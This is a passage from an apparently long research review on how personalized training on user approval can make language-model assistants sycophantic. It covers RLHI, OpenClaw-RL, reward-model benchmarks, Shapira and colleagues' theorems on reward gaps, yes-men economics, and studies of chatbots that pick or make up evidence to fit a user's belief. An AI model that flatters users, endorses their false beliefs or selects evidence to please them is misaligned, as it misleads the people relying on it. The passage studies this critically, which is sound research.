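Approval therefore means different things in the two versions. For rewrites, it is inferred from a complaint, assuming the user would prefer an answer that does what the complaint asked. But GPT-4o's category also covers messages that aren't complaints. In one example, a user asked what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asked how its social classes see the practice. The second question might just be curiosity. For User-Based Rewards, no one expressed approval, and the preference is a model's guess from a five-point description.

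Jin and colleagues also kept only the users' messages from WildChat and replaced the assistant's replies with new ones written by a Llama model. The reply marked as rejected in training is therefore not the one the user complained about.

The rewriting instructions require the model to follow safety and ethical guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, but they don't require it to check whether the user's complaint is correct. If someone replies that antibiotics do cure colds and asks for a new version, the model is supposed to revise accordingly. A filter then discards any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original. With this filter and some further quality checks, training improved the overall win rate by 23.4 points, compared with only 2.5 points without them. But whether the filter would discard the antibiotics rewrite depends on whether the reward model gives more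 weight to accuracy than to giving this user what they asked for.

Jin and colleagues tested RLHI on held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model, playing the part of the user, compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original one. The starting Llama model won 32.5 percent of these comparisons. Training with User-Based Rewards raised this to 51.3 percent, and the same training with a reward that ignored the persona raised it to 47.9 percent, so most of the improvement came from writing answers that score well in general. The persona made more difference when o3 judged only how well an answer fitted it. The model then won 61.0 percent of comparisons when the reward used the persona and 52.7 percent when it didn't.

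Ten recruited participants also judged 50 turns each and preferred the two RLHI models to the starting model 73 and 74 percent of the time. But they were judging answers to other people's requests, so this test didn't measure whether the original users would have approved.

### Training on every reply

RLHI learns from a fixed collection of old conversations. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a personal agent while the person is using it. The agent runs in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can read and write files on the user's computer. After each agent action, a second model, the judge, extracts up to two signals from what happens next, such as the user's reply or a tool's output.

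The evaluative signal is a score of +1, −1 or 0. Under its instructions, the judge gives +1 if the user moves on or says thanks, or if a tool runs successfully. It gives −1 if the user asks for a retry, rephrases the request, or wants any change or correction, and 0 if the reaction is unclear.

The directive signal records what the agent should have done instead. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and checks how the probability of each likely token changes. Training then pushes the agent, which won't see the hint next time, toward the probabilities it would have given with the hint. The push on token v is

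A(v) = p(v) · clip(log P_hint(v) − log P(v), −C, C),

where P(v) is the token's probability without the hint, P_hint(v) is its probability with the hint, and p(v) is its share of the probability among the agent's few likeliest tokens. The clip function limits the difference to the range from −C to C. If a hint raises a token from 5 to 40 percent, the difference in logarithms is about 2.1, and with C set to 1, as in the tests with personal agents, the system cuts it to 1. Without this limit, a few extreme differences can make training unstable. The judge also writes three versions of each hint, and the system uses the one that changes the agent's likeliest tokens the least.

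Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds, the agent explains that they don't, and the user replies, "No, just tell me which one to ask for." The scoring rules give the explanation −1. A judge following its instructions might also write the hint "Name a specific antibiotic", which would train the agent to do that instead. If the user had replied "Thanks, I didn't know that", the same explanation would have scored +1. Approval here means the user's immediate reaction, and the rules don't require the judge to check whether the user's correction is right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading corrections could poison a model that learns this way, and they call for stronger filtering.

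Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw-RL with three users simulated by a language model, all working on school maths. The student wanted solutions that didn't look like AI writing, with no bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments of at least 100 tokens. The teacher wanted friendly comments, identified by phrases such as "well done!" The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row. They compared OpenClaw-RL with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store notes about the user without changing the model's weights.

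| Method | Sessions, one model shared by the three users | Sessions, a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly helped. But training was no faster than keeping notes when each user had their own model, and was ahead only when the three users shared one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences overlap in what they require of the policy. An advantage that depends on sharing is a weak argument for giving every person a separately trained agent, although trained weights, unlike notes, take up no space in the prompt.

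All three preferences are about form, but the teacher's could also affect what the comments say. After training, one comment on a correct solution changed from a bare statement of the answer to several sentences of praise, including "Brilliant work!" The test counts friendly phrases, so it doesn't measure whether comments on wrong solutions still explain the mistake.

### Comparing the methods on held-out choices

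Researchers usually test their own method on their own data, so the results are hard to compare. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran eight methods on the same three datasets and measured how often each predicted a user's held-out choices. The dataset of Reddit summaries contains the choices of five human raters. The other two datasets use simulated users. P-SOUPS has six, with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, and Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as its users.

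The benefit of personalization depended mostly on how much the users disagreed. It was largest on P-SOUPS, where they disagreed about nearly every pair. Dong and colleagues report gaps of up to 36 percent between methods when disagreement is strong. On the Reddit summaries, where each rater agreed with the majority more than 80 percent of the time, all methods but one did about equally well. The exception was a language model prompted with three of the user's past choices, which was close to guessing on every dataset.

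The best method overall was the reward-model version of Li and colleagues' approach, which learns from everyone's choices and gives each user an embedding. It beat the second-best method, a separate reward model for each person, by up to 6 percent. Dong and colleagues had thousands of comparisons for each user, which probably explains why separate models did well here but poorly in the study by Shenfeld and colleagues. Separate models are a strong baseline when data are plentiful, but someone who has just started using an assistant has rarely provided that much.

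Separate models were also best at learning minority preferences. One of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time. The separate model learned this user's preferences, the collaborative model learned them only in part, and the pooled model failed to learn them. So sharing across users, which helps when each person has given few ratings, can still pull an unusual person's model toward the average.

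Dong and colleagues also looked for side effects. They took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well, trained it further on individual users' choices, and tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. After training on the two synthetic datasets, the model predicted users' choices better, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20 percent. After training on the Reddit summaries, it barely changed.

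The 20 percent decline is in a reward model's judgement, and nobody tuned an assistant to these rewards to see whether its answers became less safe. The simulated users in P-SOUPS prefer different levels of expertise, detail and styles, but none of them asks for bad reasoning. Training on their choices still apparently made the reward model worse at recognizing good reasoning. An assistant tuned to such a reward could become less likely to correct mistakes, even if its user never rewarded agreement.

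### Does a better reward give a better assistant?

Dong and colleagues tested only the reward models. Rezk and colleagues also examined answers produced using reward models, and found that a more accurate reward often made no difference to the answers.

They first checked whether the combined score used in reward-guided decoding, the policy's probability plus the reward, is still higher for the answer a user preferred. On Reddit summaries, one simple personalized reward model predicted 77 percent of choices by itself, but only 50 to 55 percent when combined with the policy. The policy alone predicted 62 to 65 percent, so adding this reward made the predictions worse. LoRE, which weights shared base rewards much as PReF does, predicted 83 percent alone and 81 percent when combined with the policy.

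The methods' ranking by reward accuracy was a poor guide to their ranking by combined accuracy. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31. Each figure compares only about eight methods, so it is imprecise, but examples like these show that a reward model's accuracy can be lost in combination. On PRISM, no personalized reward model predicted choices better than the pooled one, which was right 78 percent of the time. VPL was nearly ten points less accurate than the pooled model by itself, but about as accurate in combination.

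They then tested the writing itself with Pref-LaMP, a test they built in which the system writes a title for a researcher's abstract. The researcher's real title counts as the preferred answer, and the title of a similar paper by someone else counts as the rejected one. They could then compare the system's title with the real one using ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in words from 0 to 100.

Without steering, a 7-billion-parameter policy had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.5. Steering it with either LoRE's reward model or the pooled one gave 46.0, even though LoRE's predicted 66 percent of the preferences and the pooled one 85 percent. Putting a few similar examples of the person's own titles in the prompt gave 48.9. The same technique did worst in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, but the model there had to predict a choice between two answers instead of only imitating a style.

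Rezk and colleagues also show that it is misleading to evaluate a reward model's results with its own scores. By its own scores, the pooled reward model improved the titles in 99.9 percent of cases. GenARM, a method designed for steering token by token, improved them in 99.8 percent by its own scores with the same policy, but its titles overlapped slightly less with the real ones than unsteered titles did.

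However, Pref-LaMP is an odd test of personal approval because it uses titles researchers wrote rather than answers they chose. The rejected title also belongs to another paper, so a reward model can often identify the right one by matching it to the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. That would explain why the pooled model did so well, and why its accuracy didn't help with writing in a person's style. Rezk and colleagues also didn't train a policy for each user with reinforcement learning, so their results mainly concern reward-guided decoding. They did test P-DPO, which trains a shared policy with user embeddings, but at the smallest model size it improved the overlap by only 0.3 points over an untuned model.

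The link between reward and behaviour was stronger in the test by Shenfeld and colleagues, whose volunteers preferred the personalized answers two-thirds of the time. The strength of the link appears to depend on the method and the task. An assistant built with a reward model that scores agreement highly may therefore not agree with its user, and the user may not like the assistant even if the reward model predicts their choices accurately. Researchers have to examine a personalized assistant's answers to find out whether it is sycophantic.

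### Users who are wrong

The studies by Dong, Rezk, Jin, Wang, Sui and their colleagues measure how well a model predicts held-out choices or labels, how often a judge prefers its answers, how closely its text matches what a person wrote, or how quickly a simulated user is satisfied. None of them reports testing how often a personalized model endorses a user's false beliefs. Dong and colleagues mention filter bubbles and the reinforcement of biases as risks, but they don't test for either.

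Most of these measures would give a sycophantic assistant better scores if the user preferred sycophancy. Suppose someone always prefers to hear that antibiotics cure colds. A reward model that learned this preference would predict their choices better, and an assistant tuned to it would win more comparisons judged from their point of view and take fewer sessions to satisfy them. RewardBench has answers that are right whatever the user thinks, but Dong and colleagues used it to test reward models, not assistants.

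Jin and colleagues came closest, in an experiment on mathematics. They took 10,000 faulty solutions in which human annotators had marked the errors, and simulated users who pointed out the first wrong step without correcting it. Training on rewrites prompted by these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. So learning from objections can make a model more accurate when the objections are correct, as they all were in this experiment. Researchers could add simulated users who object to correct steps and count how often the trained model abandons a right answer.

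## Formal conditions under which optimizing approval increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove under what conditions optimizing a reward makes an assistant endorse false beliefs more often than the starting policy did. They also identify the pattern in people's choices that leads to such a reward.

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds, and every possible answer either agrees with the user or corrects the claim. The starting policy agrees 30 percent of the time. Will tuning raise or lower that figure?

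### How tuning reweights answers

Shapira and colleagues start from the same ideal policy as Li and colleagues in the first section, but they write it as

new probability = starting probability · e^(β · score) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(β · score) over the starting policy's answers. Here β multiplies the score instead of dividing it, so in this section a larger β means more optimization pressure. A β of 4 here corresponds to a penalty weight of a quarter there.

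Suppose, for simplicity, that every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.405 higher than every correcting answer. Tuning then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.405β). At β = 1 this factor is 1.5, so the odds rise from 30:70 to 45:70, and the policy agrees 39 percent of the time. It agrees 76 percent of the time at β = 5 and 96 percent at β = 10.

Real scores vary within each group. The general theorem is that

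change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(β · score)) / Z,

where A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The covariance, taken over the starting policy's answers, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights e^(β · score) than correcting ones. Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

change = p · (1 − p) · (m1 − m0) / Z.

Here p is the starting rate of agreement, m1 is the average weight of the agreeing answers, and m0 is the average weight of the correcting ones. Agreement therefore rises exactly when m1 is larger than m0. (Shapira and colleagues use the same two averages to calculate a penalty on agreement that would prevent the rise.)

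Nothing in the proof is specific to agreement, so A could equally mark answers that contain praise, or answers that match an unstated opinion the system has inferred from the user's history.

The factor p · (1 − p) is largest when the starting policy agrees half the time and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind of answer. If the policy starts out agreeing about antibiotics only once in a thousand answers, the same reward raises the rate to just 0.8 percent at β = 5 and about 5 percent at β = 10. So a policy that already gives the right answer almost every time, whatever the user believes, changes little unless the pressure is very strong. Tolety and colleagues expect personalization to cause the least trouble on factual questions, and this result is consistent with that, at least for questions the policy can answer reliably.

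### Average scores and extreme scores

When the pressure is weak, e^(β · score) is close to 1 + β · score, and the theorem reduces to

change ≈ β · p · (1 − p) · reward gap.

The reward gap is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus the average reward of the correcting answers to the same prompt. In the example it is 0.405, and at β = 1 the approximation predicts a rise of 8.5 points, close to the true 9.1. When the pressure is weak enough, agreement rises if the gap is positive and falls if it is negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that this always holds for some range of β, but the range can be very narrow.

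Under strong optimization pressure, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 percent of the agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1 percent, which endorse the user's theory in an especially charming way, score 3. The reward gap is −0.97, so corrections score higher on average. At β = 1, agreement falls from 30 to 16 percent. But it rises to 23 percent at β = 2 and 64 percent at β = 3, where each answer that scores 3 has a weight of about 8,100 and each correction has a weight of about 20. A developer who checked only the average gap would have expected tuning to reduce sycophancy.

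In Shapira and colleagues' own example, the opposite happens, and a few very high-scoring corrections outweigh an average preference for agreement. They also plotted real reward scores for three randomly chosen prompts and found distributions skewed to varying degrees, so averages alone may be misleading in practice too.

For best-of-N, the corresponding theorem is

change = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

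where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question. As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks toward zero for all but the highest-ranked answers, so the result depends on which kind of answer is more common at the very top. This formula describes best-of-N exactly, barring ties, whereas real reinforcement learning only approximates the ideal policy.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of the gap may not matter. In the simple example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the system returns a correction only if all N drafts are corrections. The chance of that is 0.7^N, so at N = 4 the user sees agreement 76 percent of the time, whether the gap is 0.405 or 0.004. Real scores overlap, so small gaps have less effect than in this example, but a slight preference in the reward may still change behaviour substantially.

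### From a person's choices to the reward gap

A gap of 0.405 corresponds to a mild preference, where the user picks the agreeing answer in 60 percent of mixed pairs (comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer to the same prompt). In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that the person picks the first. Here the odds are 1.5 to 1, and ln 1.5 = 0.405. If the user picks the agreeing answer in 40 percent of mixed pairs, the gap is −0.405, and tuning at β = 5 reduces agreement from 30 to 5 percent.

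When answers differ within each group, Shapira and colleagues average these log odds over all mixed pairs:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the chance that the rater picks the agreeing answer of the pair. They call B the mixed-pair bias statistic. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't enter into it. Shapira and colleagues prove that if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, the reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive. Their proof in fact shows that the two numbers are equal.

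B can be positive even if the raters don't favour either side of a debate. They might prefer answers that match the user's view on rent control, whether the user supports it or opposes it. A reward model trained on these choices learns to score agreement itself more highly, even though both opinions appear equally often in the data.

However, B can be negative even when agreement wins most mixed pairs. Suppose 90 percent of the agreeing answers are mildly worded and beat corrections 60 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent are fawning and win only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of mixed pairs overall, yet B is about −0.09, because the lopsided losses have large negative log odds. By the weak-pressure rule, tuning should make agreement less common.

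In this example, that's only true for β below about 0.1. Above that, agreement rises, reaching 75 percent at β = 5. Tuning first removes the grovelling answers, and once they are rare it mainly increases the mild ones. The assistant ends up more sycophantic than it started, but in a form that's harder to notice. So even a correct measurement of B may not predict what happens at the optimization pressure a developer actually uses.

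B can also mislead if the rater's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a rater with circular preferences, who usually prefers an agreeing answer to one correction, that correction to a second one, and the second correction to the agreeing answer. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. B is 0.32, but the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.07.

They therefore prove a bound for imperfect fits. If all the true and predicted probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the model's predictions are off by ε on average, then

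reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ · (1 − δ)).

For the user who picks agreement 60 percent of the time, with δ at 0.2, the bound guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below 6.5 percentage points. The personalized models in the earlier sections often predicted only 60 to 70 percent of real people's choices. We can't tell from that accuracy whether their average error is below the threshold, because even a model with no error couldn't predict much better for a user who chooses at random 60–40.

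### Reward gaps in existing models

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models trained on human choices, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions with a hint of the user's opinion added. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In other cases, the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

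For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. The supportive answers had the higher average reward score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

The reward favoured correction on most of the prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human approval always pushes an assistant toward agreement. But on a large share of the prompts, 30 to 40 percent, optimizing the reward would tend to reinforce a mistake.

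Several features of the test make that share uncertain. The supportive answers may also have been warmer or less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment, so the reward models may have scored these answers higher for their style rather than their agreement. Some prompts also contained no mistake, and a positive gap on those isn't a sign of sycophancy. In one of the three prompts whose scores they plotted, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. In one of their listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer.

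Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested newer reward models in a way that avoids some of these problems. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user offered no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The four newer models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 58 percent of cases. An older model, from the same DeBERTa family as the smallest in Shapira and colleagues' test, did so in 63 percent, but this figure is hard to interpret because the model agreed with correct suggestions only 60 percent of the time. The newer models could clearly rank the answers correctly, but the user's opinion often changed the ranking.

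Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, then used the same reward model to pick best-of-N answers from a different language model. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on those with a negative one.

This result was partly inevitable, because the reward model that ranked supportive answers higher in the first step also picked the answers in the second. Still, the test shows that a gap measured on answers written to instructions also appears in answers that another model writes without them. The evidence about training is more limited because it comes from a single pair of models. A version of the same language model that developers had tuned with reinforcement learning agreed with users more often than the untuned version.

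### Two users, together and apart

Shapira and colleagues treat raters as a population and don't apply their theorems to personalized reward models. But the mathematics doesn't require more than one rater, so P can also be the chance that one particular user picks the agreeing answer. What follows is an inference from their theorems, not one of their results.

Suppose Carol and Dan both believe that antibiotics cure colds. Carol picks the agreeing answer in 60 percent of mixed pairs, and Dan picks it in 40 percent. Take equal numbers of users like each of them and pool their choices. The agreeing answer now wins half the time, so the pooled reward gap is about zero, and tuning leaves agreement where it was. If each user gets their own reward model, their assistants move apart:

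| Pressure β | Carol's own reward | Dan's own reward | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untuned) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% | 30% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 96% | under 1% | 30% |

Carol and Dan differ by only two choices in ten, but at β = 5 Carol's assistant confirms the false belief three times out of four and Dan's almost never does. The average rate of agreement rises from 30 percent to 41 percent, because a rate that starts at 30 percent has more room to rise than to fall.

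Personalization can still help some users. If there are three users like Carol for every one like Dan, the agreeing answer wins 55 percent of the pooled comparisons, and at β = 5 the pooled reward raises agreement to 54 percent for all of them. Dan, who prefers to be corrected, would be much better off with his own reward model. Gârbacea and Li and colleagues object to this kind of harm from pooling, which here falls on the minority of users who want the truth.

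Individuals may also have larger gaps than crowds. If half the users pick agreement 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent, the pooled gap is again zero, but the personal gaps are 2.94 and −2.94. At β = 1, these gaps move the two groups to 89 and 2 percent agreement, respectively.

All these figures assume that the system has learned each user's preferences exactly. With only ten mixed pairs from Carol, there is a 17 percent chance that she picks the correction more often than the agreement, and a 20 percent chance of a tie. A reward fitted to those choices alone could push her assistant toward corrections even though she tends to prefer agreement. Most methods also use other people's ratings, so the gap they learn for a new user would at first be close to everyone else's. Carol's and Dan's assistants would then diverge only as their ratings accumulated, and might not diverge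 at all if the reward has little effect on what the policy writes, as Rezk and colleagues found for some methods.

Carol's 60 percent rate may not hold on every subject, either. B depends on the prompt as well as the rater, and she may welcome corrections about cooking but resent them about medicine. A personalized reward model with only a few weights per user can't represent many such distinctions. If most of her ratings concern a subject on which she prefers agreement, the model may predict the same preference on subjects where she doesn't have it. Researchers have little direct evidence about this. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* notes that we have a limited understanding of how each approach to personalization contributes to sycophancy.

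### When the person who asked is the judge

The theorems give the direction of the change once we know how a person chooses, but they don't establish whether real users are more like Carol or Dan. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why B might be positive, one of which would apply especially to personalized assistants.

Raters may prefer an answer that seems kind to the user or lets the user save face, even if they don't share the user's belief. A stranger judging the conversation could have this preference too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views.

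The second is self-agreement. Raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, so a rater who shares the user's misconception will think an answer that agrees with the user is accurate. This can happen even when the rater has no taste for flattery and is trying to pick the correct answer.

Self-agreement should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, which Shapira and colleagues call author-coupled labelling. In an invented example, one person in ten believes that antibiotics cure colds. In mixed pairs, believers pick the agreeing answer 90 percent of the time and everyone else picks it 20 percent of the time. If randomly chosen people judge the answers, the agreeing answer wins 27 percent of comparisons, and tuning at β = 1 lowers the model's rate of agreement from 30 to 14 percent. But believers write most of the prompts that assert the belief. If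 they also judge the answers, the agreeing answer wins 90 percent of comparisons, and the same tuning raises the rate of agreement from 30 to 79 percent. The population and its biases are the same in both cases, but the second leaves out the judgments of the nine people in ten who know that antibiotics don't cure colds.

On this basis, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled feedback makes reward models and policies more sycophantic than independent labelling does. Feedback from individual users is usually author-coupled, because someone who taps a thumbs-up button, or replies to an assistant trained with RLHI or OpenClaw-RL, is judging an answer to their own request.

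A developer could avoid this by having each user judge answers to other people's prompts. A method like PReF, which selects its own comparisons, could be set up this way. The user would then have no stake in having been right in front of the assistant. Self-agreement would remain, because Carol would still prefer answers that say antibiotics cure colds when somebody else had asked. The developer also can't replace the user with independent raters, as they could for an ordinary reward model, because a personalized one is meant to predict that particular user's judgement.

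The conjecture could still be wrong. People who ask about their own cold have a reason to want the right answer, while a paid stranger may not bother to check it. Many users also ask because they're unsure, and may be glad to learn that their guess was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports a similarly small net preference for inappropriate agreement, about two points, among Chatbot Arena's users and among crowdworkers told to judge as if they had written the requests. But the two groups saw different prompts and answers, so the comparison is inconclusive. A proper test would have both the prompt writers and a group of strangers judge the same pairs of answers.

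## Why a person who wants the truth may still reward agreement

People who want only the truth may still reward answers that agree with them, because they have to judge answers they can't check and their own opinion is often the best guide they have. Economists have shown that this can be rational.

### Judged against the boss's opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's personal judgement of their work. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model. A boss needs to know some number X, such as the best price for a product. A worker can investigate and form an estimate S, which is more accurate the harder they work. The boss has only a rougher estimate, B. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the boss can reward good work only by paying more when the worker's report is closer to B. This encourages effort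 because B is probably near X, so a worker who gets close to X will usually be close to B too.

However, the worker can also try to find out B directly. As an invented example, suppose the average squared error is 1 for the worker's estimate and 4 for the boss's. The worker has also picked up a hint H about what the boss thinks, with an average squared error of 5. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and nobody knows anything else about X, the report that comes closest to B on average is

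report = S + w · (H − S), where w = (1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 5) = 0.5.

A worker who believes the right price is 100, and hears that the boss favours 120, should therefore report 110. If the boss does favour 120 and assumes the report is honest, weighing the two properly gives 112, whereas an honest report would have led to 104. A boss who realises that the worker shifts reports this way can't do any better without knowing what the worker heard. In both cases, the boss's final estimate of X has an average squared error of 2.4, compared with 0.8 after an honest report.

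The boss in this model doesn't enjoy flattery, but workers still have an incentive to conform because the firm has to motivate them to work. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better without incentive pay. A worker on a fixed salary gains nothing by distorting a report, but also has less reason to investigate. The same trade-off applies to training on approval, since weaker optimization reduces both the assistant's incentive to agree and what it learns about being helpful.

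Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms must choose between effort and honesty. They show that under well-designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, the worker will both make the effort and report truthfully. Subjective evaluation therefore doesn't make yes-men inevitable, but the firm has to design the contract carefully. A user who clicks on the better of two answers isn't designing the AI's incentives, so the developer would have to do that.

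Another objection, from Overcoming Bias, is that a boss in this model should hide their opinion until the report is in, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their views clear. The post suggests that these bosses want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Users of an assistant often state their opinions for more ordinary reasons, such as explaining what they need. Opinions are also harder to hide from a personalized system, because it can infer them from past choices. In the model, the user's history is a hint about B that becomes more accurate with every rating. If the hint's average squared error falls from 5 to 1.25, w rises to 0.8, and the worker in the example reports 116.

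### Agreement as a sign of quality

Prendergast's boss pays for closeness to B, but an adviser can also earn a good rating by agreeing with someone who only wants to know how reliable the adviser is. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias And Reputation*, start from the premise that a rational reader who is unsure of a news outlet's quality will think better of it when its reports match the reader's expectations. Outlets can therefore build a reputation for quality by slanting their reports toward their readers' beliefs.

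Suppose a user is 80 percent sure that A is true rather than B, and asks an adviser who is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing at random. A perfect adviser says A whenever A is true, which the user expects 80 percent of the time, while a guesser says A half the time. If the adviser says A, Bayes' rule gives

P(perfect, given "A") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62 percent.

If the adviser says B, the same calculation gives 29 percent. Given what the user knows, a surprising answer is more likely to come from a guesser, so the user has made no mistake.

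Now suppose the user learns the truth before rating the adviser. A perfect adviser is always right and a guesser is right half the time, so a correct answer raises the chance that the adviser is perfect to 67 percent, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. These figures don't depend on what the user first believed:

| User's initial confidence in A | Rating at once, adviser says A | Rating at once, adviser says B | Rating after the outcome, right | Rating after the outcome, wrong |
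|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 80% | 62% | 29% | 67% | 0% |
| 95% | 66% | 9% | 67% | 0% |

An immediate rating depends on the user's prior belief as well as on the adviser's quality. As the user's confidence grows, the rating for contradicting them falls, while the rating for agreeing barely rises. Suppose a user favors A, but the adviser has good evidence for B and thinks it 70 percent likely. If the user rates the advice immediately, the adviser does better by misleading them, since saying A earns 62 percent and saying B earns 29 percent. Honesty does better if the user waits for the outcome before rating, when saying B earns 47 percent on average and saying A earns 20 percent.

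Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less bias where customers get independent evidence about what really happened, and present empirical evidence consistent with this. In their model, bias can arise even though it makes everyone in the market worse off, including the outlets.

This example assumes that the user doesn't expect flattery. Suppose instead that they know guessers try to please them and say A 80 percent of the time. Either answer then leaves the chance that the adviser is perfect at 50 percent, so agreement no longer earns a better rating. If guessers always say A, only a perfect adviser would say B, so contradicting the user proves that the adviser is perfect. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, describe a similar incentive in organizations. When only the adviser knows how accurate their information is, they may defy an instruction to appear capable. An assistant trained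 on the ratings of someone who sees disagreement as a sign of ability could learn to disagree too much.

### When the evidence is chosen to fit

These models concern a single judgement, but people often ask an assistant about the same question many times, and each answer can change what they believe when they judge the next one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes what happens to a rational user whose chatbot picks examples that fit the user's current hypothesis. The user states a hypothesis, drawn at random in proportion to how likely they think each one is. The chatbot then generates an example as if that hypothesis were true, but the user does not know this and treats the example as a fair sample of the world.

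For example, suppose a chatbot user is trying to work out the rule behind some number sequences, and thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Suppose also that any particular sequence of even numbers rising by two is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. If the user proposes the narrow rule, the chatbot offers a sequence like 8-10-12, and the user's confidence in that rule rises from 50 to 91 percent. After a second such sequence, it reaches 99 percent. If the broad rule is true, a fair sample would have disproved the narrow rule on the first try nine times out of ten.

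Users who propose the broad rule mostly become certain of that rule instead. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over users and examples, belief in each hypothesis is the same after the conversation as before. Users as a group therefore get no closer to the truth, even though individual users become much more certain. If the examples were fair samples, users' beliefs would converge on the hypothesis closest to the truth.

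Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence.

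| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's own choice, with no instructions on sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise participants' thinking but given no instructions about the sequences, and 11.8 percent found the rule. The clearest difference was between the default chatbot and random sequences, in both discovery and confidence. The difference in discovery between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance. Participants also found the rule more often with random sequences than with contradictory ones, so they seem to have needed representative evidence more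 than contradiction.

The experiment lasted about five minutes and the stakes were low, whereas people who discuss politics or their health with a chatbot start with much stronger beliefs. About 16 percent of the random-sequence group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses, and this difference may have affected the comparison. The results show that selective evidence can increase people's confidence without informing them. But the experiment didn't measure approval, so it doesn't show that participants would have rated the default chatbot more highly than the random one. Batista and Griffiths mention several possible reasons for the default chatbot's choices, including training on human feedback and treating a stated guess as a request to verify it.

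Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a longer conversation. They wanted to explain cases in which people came out of long chatbot conversations with dangerous confidence in outlandish beliefs. Each of up to 100 rounds has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, picking each side with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
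2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, it reports whatever would most increase the user's belief in the stated opinion, making evidence up if necessary. Otherwise, it reports one of the two real pieces at random.
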